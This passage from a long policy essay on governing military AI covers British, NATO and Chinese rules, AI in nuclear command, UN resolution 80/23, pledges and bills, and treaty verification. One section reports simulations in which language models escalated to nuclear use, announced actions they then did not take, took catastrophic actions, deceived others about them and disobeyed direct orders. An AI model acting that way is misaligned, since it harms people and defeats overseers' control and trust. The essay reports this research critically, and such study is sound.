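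The Pentagon is right that it is odd for a private company to set the limits of war. A statute would meet that objection, because elected legislators would write it and it would apply to every supplier. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress asks Congress to set such limits in the 2027 defence act.

### Britain, NATO and China

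Britain's public rules resemble the American ones but contain less detail about particular weapons. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision would satisfy this requirement, and limits that a person sets before launch might too. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, an internal directive that is mandatory for its staff. It requires teams to assess an AI system's ethical and safety risks throughout the system's life and to get more senior approval for riskier projects.

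JSP 936 covers AI across British defence, including decision-support software, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09 but less precise about when a weapon needs special approval. The British government has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, despite criticism from a House of Lords committee in 2023. The Ministry of Defence, like the Pentagon, checks its own work.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, the ability to switch a system off, and the reduction of bias. It revised the strategy that contains them in 2024. The principles commit the allies politically, but NATO can't punish a member that ignores them, and national forces own nearly all the weapons. NATO directly controls what its own headquarters buy. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven, a system that helps to plan attacks,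 so it now has to apply its principles to that system.

China has published diplomatic positions on military AI but very little about the orders its forces follow. In a 2021 paper, it called for human control over weapons and urged states not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2022 proposal to the UN talks listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

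If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost none will qualify. Adding an off switch would exempt a weapon, even if nobody had time to use it. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China would give up very little by banning one. Its military may have stricter internal rules, and its leaders have their own reasons to keep weapons under central command. But foreign governments can't verify rules they haven't seen, and each side's uncertainty about the other strengthens the argument in Hegseth's memo that moving slowly is the greater risk.

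## What keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons human?

Nuclear-armed states are also pushed towards AI by fear of falling behind an opponent. One mistake with nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within an hour. No treaty deals with AI in nuclear command, but at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use the weapons. That decision is one step in a longer process, and whoever makes it knows little about any incoming attack beyond the information from earlier steps.

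### From the sensor to the missile

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, people and radio systems through which a government learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders. The table divides it into seven links, modelled on the American system. The last column lists possible uses of AI, because governments publish too little for outsiders to know which are in use.

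| Link | What happens | Where AI could be used |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a rocket and radars track it | Picking faint signals out of noise |
| Warning | Crews and computers judge whether the signal is a missile | Recognising launches, filtering out false alarms |
| Assessment | Officers work out who fired and at what | Predicting targets and damage |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president and present options | Drafting and ranking options, choosing targets |
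| Decision | The president chooses an option or waits | Making the choice, which no government openly proposes |
| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it in code | Routing messages around damaged equipment |
| Launch | Crews verify the order and fire | Missile guidance |

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini (European Leadership Network) of American, Chinese and Russian sources. Sources from all three countries describe a role for AI in early warning, command and targeting. Russian sources describe AI as already supporting day-to-day decisions, and some say it could help plan retaliation. This is evidence of interest, but much weaker evidence of what any of the three countries has installed.

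In the 1980s, before modern machine learning, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system for sending launch orders if nuclear explosions had hit the country and its leaders had stopped communicating. In most accounts, a few duty officers still have to act, using authority that the leaders granted in advance. A government could therefore keep such a system and truthfully say that people make the decision to launch.

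### Why protecting the decision is not enough

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a tense week is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 weeks without an attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. If an independent and equally accurate radar network also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 99%.

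Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both systems, and that whatever makes it misread the satellite data also makes it misread the radar data. The second report then adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays near 9%. But the president, hearing that two systems agree, may believe it is 99%. A human makes the decision in both cases, so a rule that requires only a human decision would treat them the same.

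Independent evidence mattered in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive a list of options generated by an algorithm, and that the list may leave out a creative way to end a crisis. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that engineers have little data to train or test AI for nuclear command. A system could do well in simulations but fail in a real crisis, and an enemy could tamper with its training data without anyone noticing until the crisis.

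AI could also make these links safer. A better classifier might have recognised the sunlight in 1983. Faster assessment could also help, because a submarine-launched missile can arrive in well under half an hour. If software cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to think. That benefit disappears if the armed forces use the time to respond sooner, and Kimball notes that the Pentagon wants AI for "decision advantage" in a crisis.

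### What the General Assembly demanded

*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on the subject. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), on December 1, 2025. The resolution "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, not only the decision to launch, whether or not the system uses AI.

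The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Governments may withhold details for national security, and the resolution creates no inspections. It also doesn't define "control" or "oversight," so an officer watching a screen might count as oversight even with no other source of information.

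The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS.

Several of these governments explained themselves:

- **The United States, Britain and France** objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives their joint statement.
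- **Russia** considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves, RSIS reports.
- **India** wanted more discussion of concepts that states interpret differently. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), it also said that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.
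- **Pakistan** complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose, according to RSIS.

The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the resolution mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament, such as verification, but none in early warning. This does not fully explain a vote against. Switzerland also thought the text should have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it voted in favour. Japan had similar concerns about balance and abstained. RSIS argues, more convincingly, that the nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened its draft to win them over and that they had still rejected it.

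*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected more strongly to the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI, saying that the UN was moving towards centralised control of a critical technology.

Resolution 80/23 uses the word "demands", but it is only a recommendation, like the General Assembly's other resolutions on AI. The Security Council can impose duties on states, but five nuclear-armed states can veto its decisions. The resolution is also unlikely to become customary law soon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons in earlier Assembly resolutions, partly because many states had opposed them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 likewise lacks the support of the states that would have to change their behaviour.

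Non-nuclear states tried again at a UN conference on December 4, 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

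The United States, Britain and France jointly pledged in 2022, at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. They repeated the pledge on October 31, 2025, in a statement that also explained why they had not supported Mexico's draft. Because it includes "informing," the pledge also covers warning and advice. But each government can decide which software is "critical," so a program that filters radar signals may or may not be covered.

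Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Peru on November 16, 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China, but neither country gave up much by making it, since a leader has good reason to keep that power. The understanding covers none of the steps leading up to the decision. It is not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. India made a similarly narrow statement to the UN in November 2025, saying that humans would make its decisions on nuclear use.

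Russia has joined neither the three-country pledge nor the Biden–Xi understanding. It could have joined a similar commitment on November 19, 2026, when Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps for managing the risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports no commitment on AI. The dialogue could still address AI, which would fit Russia's stated preference for discussing the subject among nuclear powers first.

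US policy has moved both toward and away from requiring human control of nuclear decisions. The first version of the US declaration on military AI, in February 2023, asked states to keep humans in control of these decisions, but the final version omits this. In October 2024, the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security forbade agencies to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The prohibition ended with the rest of the framework in June 2026, though the replacement policy could restore it.

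In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". The safeguards mainly concern what happens after the president decides. The provision sets no test for warning software and no penalty, and a later Congress can repeal it.

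### Two proposals in Congress

According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The draft had not become law by December 9, 2026.

Unlike a pledge, a statute would bind future presidents' officials. Its effect would still depend on what counts as a "decision". If a model ranks three strike options and the president picks the first, an official could say that the president decided.

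Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a separate bill on June 2, 2026, to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The committee finished its draft eight days later without that ban, so Congress would have to pass it separately or add it to the defence act. Gillibrand's ban would cover an earlier step in the process. It would also be harder to apply, because planners have used computers to match weapons to targets for decades and Congress would have to distinguish AI from ordinary calculation.

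| Text | Links it reaches | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi understanding | Decision | None |
| India's statement | Decision | None |
| American, British and French pledge | "Critical" actions before and after the decision, as well as the decision | None |
| US defence act for 2025 | Mainly transmission and launch | Statement of policy |
| Resolution 80/23 | All seven | Recommendation |
| Senate committee's draft | Decision | Binding in the US if enacted |
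| Gillibrand's bill | Targeting, as part of advice | Binding in the US if enacted |

The texts that apply to the most states are the least binding. None provides for an outside check, and secrecy makes one hard to design, because an inspector who learned how a warning system works would also learn how to fool it. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those plans could do more than any rule about software, since a president who can wait an hour can have people check the radar data by hand.

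### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

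At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

*Nuclear Deployed*, a larger 2025 experiment by Rongwu Xu and colleagues, tested single AI agents instead of rivals, running 14,400 simulations of high-stakes scenarios with 12 models. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being deliberately prompted to and then deceived others about them, and some disobeyed direct orders. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

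Neither experiment measures the chance that a real command system would start a war. No government is known to let a language model choose whether to launch, and AI in early warning would more likely be a specialised program that classifies radar or satellite data. The models read short written scenarios and may have treated them as fiction or as games to win. In Payne's games, the models also had to choose from the actions he gave them, and no humans played for comparison. Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games, but even if the games were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%. Newer models may also behave differently.

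The results are more relevant to the advice a president receives than to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A staff officer could ask a general-purpose model for options in a crisis without breaking a rule that reserves the decision for the president. If the model tends to favour escalation, the president may never see the option of waiting. A safety test could easily miss this tendency if it left out the deadline that a real nuclear crisis has. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious.

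## Should military uses stay excluded, and what could replace the exclusion?

A defence ministry would not have to repeat Payne's experiment before using a language model in its crisis room. The AI laws of the EU, South Korea and Italy all exclude defence in some form, and governments have serious reasons for this. Most of those reasons support keeping armies out of civilian AI laws, but they don't justify leaving military AI without comparable rules of its own.

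### Whose job is it to regulate an army?

A national government pays for its army, sends soldiers into danger and answers to voters if the country loses a war. The EU's 27 members include neutral Ireland, nuclear-armed France and several states that border Russia. If they wrote rules on weapons together, countries that face little danger could restrict how more threatened members defend themselves.

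Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, considers this argument increasingly feeble, because the effects of military AI cross borders and EU countries already cooperate on defence. The first reason is weak, since tanks cross borders too and few people conclude that the EU should license them. The second is stronger. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research, and the 2021 regulation that created it bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. So the EU already has a binding rule on military AI, though it applies only to projects seeking money from the fund.

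Sovereignty also determines only which government should make the rules. France can reject EU rules for its army and still pass its own law requiring an outside test of targeting software.

### Can outsiders inspect secret software?

An auditor of a targeting program would learn which vehicles it fails to recognise, and an enemy who obtained that list would know how to paint its trucks to avoid recognition. The training data may also reveal what a spy satellite can detect. No government would give this information to a commercial body like those that certify lifts.

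But governments already let inspectors with security clearances into more sensitive places. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose engineers inspect the sites where the government builds and dismantles nuclear warheads. The board publishes much of its work and withholds the secret parts. It can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject, so it is a weaker check than a civilian nuclear regulator. It still gives Congress a second opinion from people who did not build what they inspect.

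A similar body for military AI would struggle to hire, because few engineers both understand machine learning and can pass security vetting, and companies pay them more than governments do. It could start with systems that help choose targets.

### Is the law of war enough?

Civilian product law is poorly suited to weapons because it is meant to keep products from hurting people, and weapons are designed to hurt them. International humanitarian law permits some killing in war and defines which attacks are lawful, so it is the right body of law for deciding whom an army may attack.

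However, it contains few duties to test. Apart from the legal review of new weapons, it mostly leaves each army to decide how much testing counts as a feasible precaution, and it sets no error rate. It also doesn't cover accidents outside armed conflict, such as a self-driving army truck hitting a villager during an exercise.

Military aviation shows that armed forces can follow both the law of war and a safety regime. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An inquiry found that the aircraft's safety assessment had been careless, and Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the defence ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. European defence ministries have also written common airworthiness requirements that closely follow the civilian ones, and each country decides whether to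 adopt them. The same method would suit AI, because it borrows the content of civilian rules without giving civilian regulators power over armed forces.

Some lawyers think military AI already has enough rules of this kind. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify said in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX replied that military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring. Gambula's point is more reassuring for an armoured vehicle, which changes little after the army accepts it, than for a model that engineers retrain every week.

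### Does restraint help the enemy?

If two armies develop the same drone, and one tests it for three months while the other sends it straight to the front, the army that skipped testing will be the only one using the drone for those three months. If both sides modify their drones every few weeks, that army may field several versions in that time.

Recent experience with landmines supports this worry. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined it and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. The five governments decided that they could no longer accept a restriction that their most likely enemy ignored.

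Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against the broader belief that a country becomes safer by dropping AI safeguards to outrun its rivals. Politicians and companies have both made this argument. At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI wrote to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the extra speed brings more security than the lost safeguards did.

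The strongest evidence is about how long a lead lasts. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Giving up a permanent safeguard for such a short-lived lead is a bad trade. But even a temporary lead can win a battle, and a gap in weapons may persist after general-purpose models converge, because weapons also depend on secret data and factories.

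Abiri's evidence that regulation doesn't slow innovation is weaker. He acknowledges that much of the research deals with environmental rules, and he credits emission standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This evidence may not apply to arms companies. Carmakers have millions of customers who may value a cleaner car, but an arms company sells to a few ministries, so a new test may only add to its costs.

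The history of weapons is better evidence for his conclusion. Partly to save money, the US Navy had hardly ever fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead before it entered the Second World War. The torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and the Navy took almost two years to fix all the faults. In Iraq in 2003, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. More testing before either war would have made the American side stronger.

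Abiri argues that deregulation harms security by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later helping small groups work towards biological weapons, and finally removing the means of controlling far more capable AI. These harms come mostly from loosening civilian rules, so they don't show that an army should accept more limits on its own weapons. His point about biology is still strong, because a country that screens DNA orders makes an attack by its own residents harder, whatever its rivals do.

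Whether restraint helps an enemy therefore depends on the rule. An army benefits from testing its drones, checking that target data are current and keeping records of attacks even if its enemies do none of this, though the work causes some delay. The argument about rivals is a poor objection to such rules. It is a fair objection to a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, because a government that accepts the ban gives up a tactic and will want its enemies to give it up too.

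### Military software in civilian life

Excluding defence would be easier to justify if military software stayed in the military. Besliu describes two projects that received money from the European Defence Fund. An €18 million project involving the German company Hensoldt develops AI for military settings where data are scarce. A €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra automates the response to cyberattacks on military networks. Both companies also develop dual-use AI, and Indra offers one AI product for both defence and modernising civil infrastructure. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends.

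The AI Act applies as soon as someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks that is too late, because by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. A provider that can't document its data should fail the assessment, but the provider will usually carry out that assessment itself.

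Face recognition shows what could go wrong when police buy software that an army has used. Israel's military intelligence has used software from the company Corsight to help identify possible targets, and Corsight claims it can recognise a person with less than half the face visible. An army might accept more false matches than a police force should, particularly if analysts check each one against other intelligence. A police force that bought the same product would get settings and data chosen for a war.

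Besliu's article documents the opportunity for such transfers, and Hensoldt says that customers have not used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. It would still be worth requiring any project that takes public money for dual-use AI to keep the records it would later need under the AI Act, in a classified file if necessary, because this precaution would take little effort.

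### How civilian rules affect armies anyway

Civilian AI rules also change what armies can get, because armies buy from the same few AI companies as everyone else. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, calls the boundaries of military exclusions porous and warns that defence ministries "cannot afford to think [themselves] special". The paper, sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, mostly treats these effects as a problem for ministries to manage.

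The effects vary with what the civilian rule covers:

- **Suppliers.** Duties on general-purpose models can change or delay the models that armies build on. A competition ruling that broke up a large AI company would also change whom they could buy from.
- **Standards.** Military and civilian drones may share the same airspace, so an army has reasons to use the civilian safety standard even where no law requires it.
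- **Data.** Privacy and copyright law limit what a company can use for training, and rules on data transfers can make it harder for allies to develop a system together.
- **Liability.** The law of war governs operations, but a court could apply ordinary civil law to an accident in a depot or an office.
- **Registers.** A public database could leave out military systems and still list the commercial models underneath them, which would help an enemy look for weaknesses.

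Some of these effects help where uses are irreversible. If the EU's Code of Practice requires a company to test whether a model can help with chemical weapons, an army that buys the model benefits from the test. The protection is limited because civilian tests are designed to find civilian failures. A translation program could score well on everyday Arabic and still fail on the names of weapon parts, as the Israeli program did. An army may also retrain the model or obtain a version with fewer safeguards.

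NATO could turn some of this influence into explicit military standards. It has experience getting allies to agree on technical details, and its data and AI review board has been working on a certificate for responsible AI. Cheverton notes that the certificate was not public in mid-2025 and that NATO can't enforce one. An ally might comply anyway if its systems otherwise couldn't work with those of other allies.

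### What could replace the exclusion?

None of the proposed replacements would cover everything that the AI Act leaves out, and they differ most in who can stop them.

| Replacement | What it would require | Who could block or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty negotiated outside the CCW | Members give up some autonomous weapons and restrict others | No state has a veto, but any state can stay out |
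| General Assembly mandate | A conference that negotiates a treaty and can decide by vote | More than a third of the states voting, and any state can stay out of the treaty |
| National statute | Tests, an outside check and records before first use | The legislature's majority, or in the US a president's veto |
| Purchase conditions | Evidence from the supplier before the ministry pays | The ministry, or a supplier it can't replace |
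| Incident reporting | Units report errors and near misses to a central office | The ministry, or units that keep quiet |
| Confidence-building measures | Rivals exchange notices and agree on conduct | Either side |

### Treaties without a veto

Campaigners' favourite precedents are two treaties that governments negotiated after consensus talks failed. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments signed that convention in December 2008. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) credits their success to a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear deadlines and wide participation, and recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. It predicted that the CCW would at best produce a diluted voluntary commitment, and the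 weak mandate of November 2026 is consistent with that.

States find a common purpose more easily when opponents don't take part, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The treaties still had some effect in countries that didn't join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 and cited weak orders and the political climate. But in 2023 the US sent cluster munitions from its old stocks to Ukraine. Stigma would probably work less well on autonomous weapons, because the technology they use, such as image recognition, can come from companies that also sell it to farmers and don't look like arms manufacturers.

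Austria, Mexico and the five other countries that pressed for a new protocol before the Review Conference are the most likely to start a separate process. They may prefer to wait, since they proposed holding talks inside the CCW (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but that a separate process depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 (Inter Press Service, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

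The UN General Assembly offers another way around a veto. It voted in December 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and a conference adopted the treaty seven months later. The Assembly can also adopt a text that was blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a CCW draft could take it to the Assembly in 2028 if it is blocked.

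States that want negotiations would probably have the votes to start them. The Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the states that vote for or against, and abstentions don't count. If the 98 states that campaigners list as supporters voted in favor, opponents would need 50 votes to stop them. Only five states opposed the October 2026 resolution. It would be harder to get the states that have the weapons to join a treaty, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

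### Rules that one country can adopt

A national statute could cover software that recommends targets, which every treaty proposal omits. It might require testing under realistic conditions, let a security-cleared inspector from outside the defence ministry see the results before first use, and make emergency exceptions expire after a fixed time. The government could still act quickly in wartime, but it would have to present the evidence afterwards. The governing party can block such a law, and armed forces usually have more influence on defence committees than the foreign civilians a mistake would kill.

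Csernatoni wants the EU to create a framework for dual-use and military AI that copies the AI Act's levels of risk. The EU can't pass ordinary legislation under its foreign and security policy, and it generally makes defence decisions unanimously, so one government could block a decision. Voluntary requirements that follow the airworthiness model are more realistic.

A ministry can set conditions on its purchases without a new law. It can refuse to pay until a supplier provides test results, documentation and a way to roll back a bad update. The European Defence Fund's condition on autonomous weapons shows that several countries can set such conditions together. The example is limited, though, because the Fund pays for research and development, and a Commission spokesman told Besliu that its role "does not go further than that".

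Incident reporting would help armies find faults that no single unit can recognise. Suppose a flaw causes one wrong recommendation in 10,000, and each of 20 units handles 2,000 recommendations a month. Each unit would meet the flaw about once every five months and might dismiss it as bad luck. A shared record would gain about four cases a month, enough to show a pattern. Soldiers may fear that a report will lead to a prosecution. After a crash, the US Air Force reduces that fear by holding a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate investigation that produces a public report. Legal investigations must remain independent of any confidential channel so that it can't be used to hide war crimes.

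Rivals who won't limit their weapons can sometimes agree on how to operate them. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement made a collision less likely to start a war, without reducing either fleet. An equivalent for AI could include notice of large tests, signals that mark a vessel as autonomous, and a hotline for accidents. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and describe confidence-building measures as an alternative.

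They also explain why the telephone line might not be enough. If an autonomous boat fires on a foreign patrol, its owner may be unable to say why or to promise that it won't happen again. A government that kept good records of the system's inputs could at least show them to the other side.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control between enemies usually depends on verification. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, two missiles that looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, experts built a detector that told them apart by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. Satellites also helped monitor compliance. A hidden missile force takes years to build, so a state that discovered cheating would have time to respond.

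The difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be a single line of code. Both find a target, but only the remotely controlled drone waits for a person to approve the attack. The camera, motor, chip and explosive are identical, so neither a satellite nor a neutron detector can distinguish them.

Suppose inspectors pick 300 of a country's 10,000 drones at random, examine the software and find that every drone waits for approval. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 drones, or 1% of the fleet, would act without approval that day. But if the army can update the whole fleet by radio in an hour, the result may no longer hold soon after the inspection.

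Full access to a model wouldn't settle the matter either, for the same reasons aviation regulators can't yet certify neural networks for the most critical functions. Armies would also resist giving that access.

A treaty can exist without verification, but the precedent is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz see the same obstacles in AI as in biology: many companies and laboratories can do the research, and the technology has civilian uses. Arms control has also become politically harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although warheads are much easier to count than software.

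### What verification researchers propose

Most current work concerns the training of large models, which needs buildings full of specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to cheat. It focuses on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons as another possible target for agreements. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory adapt on-site inspections and remote sensing to AI, and develop chips that can report their own use in real time.

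*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an agreement based on such chips could work. States would fit a large share of their data-centre chips with the devices and use them to prove to one another that they were following agreed rules. The other states, not the chips, would enforce the agreement by retaliating against any state that broke the rules or stopped providing proof. Their retaliation would probably include withdrawing from the agreement themselves.

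Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI. They suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than elsewhere, but they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Small autonomous weapons are a likely exception. Training a program to recognise vehicles in a camera picture takes roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and one modern chip can do that in a day. Monitoring computing power could therefore apply to a very large model that advises a general staff, but it would miss most drones.

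Another approach is to control which version of the software a weapon runs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would record each autonomous system and whether its model is fixed, exists in numbered versions, or must prove its current state. A system would lose its credential after an unauthorised learning update. The register would also store a digest of the data behind each attack, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The register would help an army that wants to control its own weapons, but one that wants to cheat could leave some drones off it. A digest also shows only that nobody has changed a record, so an entry as outdated as the one blamed for the Minab school strike would pass the check.

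Negotiators have to choose between rules that are easy to check and rules that describe the danger well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds this trade-off in deciding when states should relax limits on advanced models. The same trade-off applies to weapons. "Meaningful human control" describes what most people want, but no instrument measures it. A limit on how many armed drones a country may own would be easier to verify, but would also restrict drones that people control remotely. The paper adds that states are likely to prefer agreements they can leave, and more likely to break agreements that give them too little freedom. The landmine treaty allowed withdrawal, and five countries withdrew when they felt threatened.

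Inspectors could also check records of attacks instead of weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the order a person gave, and deposit only its digest, which reveals no secrets, with an international body. After a disputed strike, the army could open the record, and the body could confirm that nobody had changed it since the deposit. A government could still refuse to open a record or enter false information from the start, but having no record of a publicly visible strike would be harder to explain.
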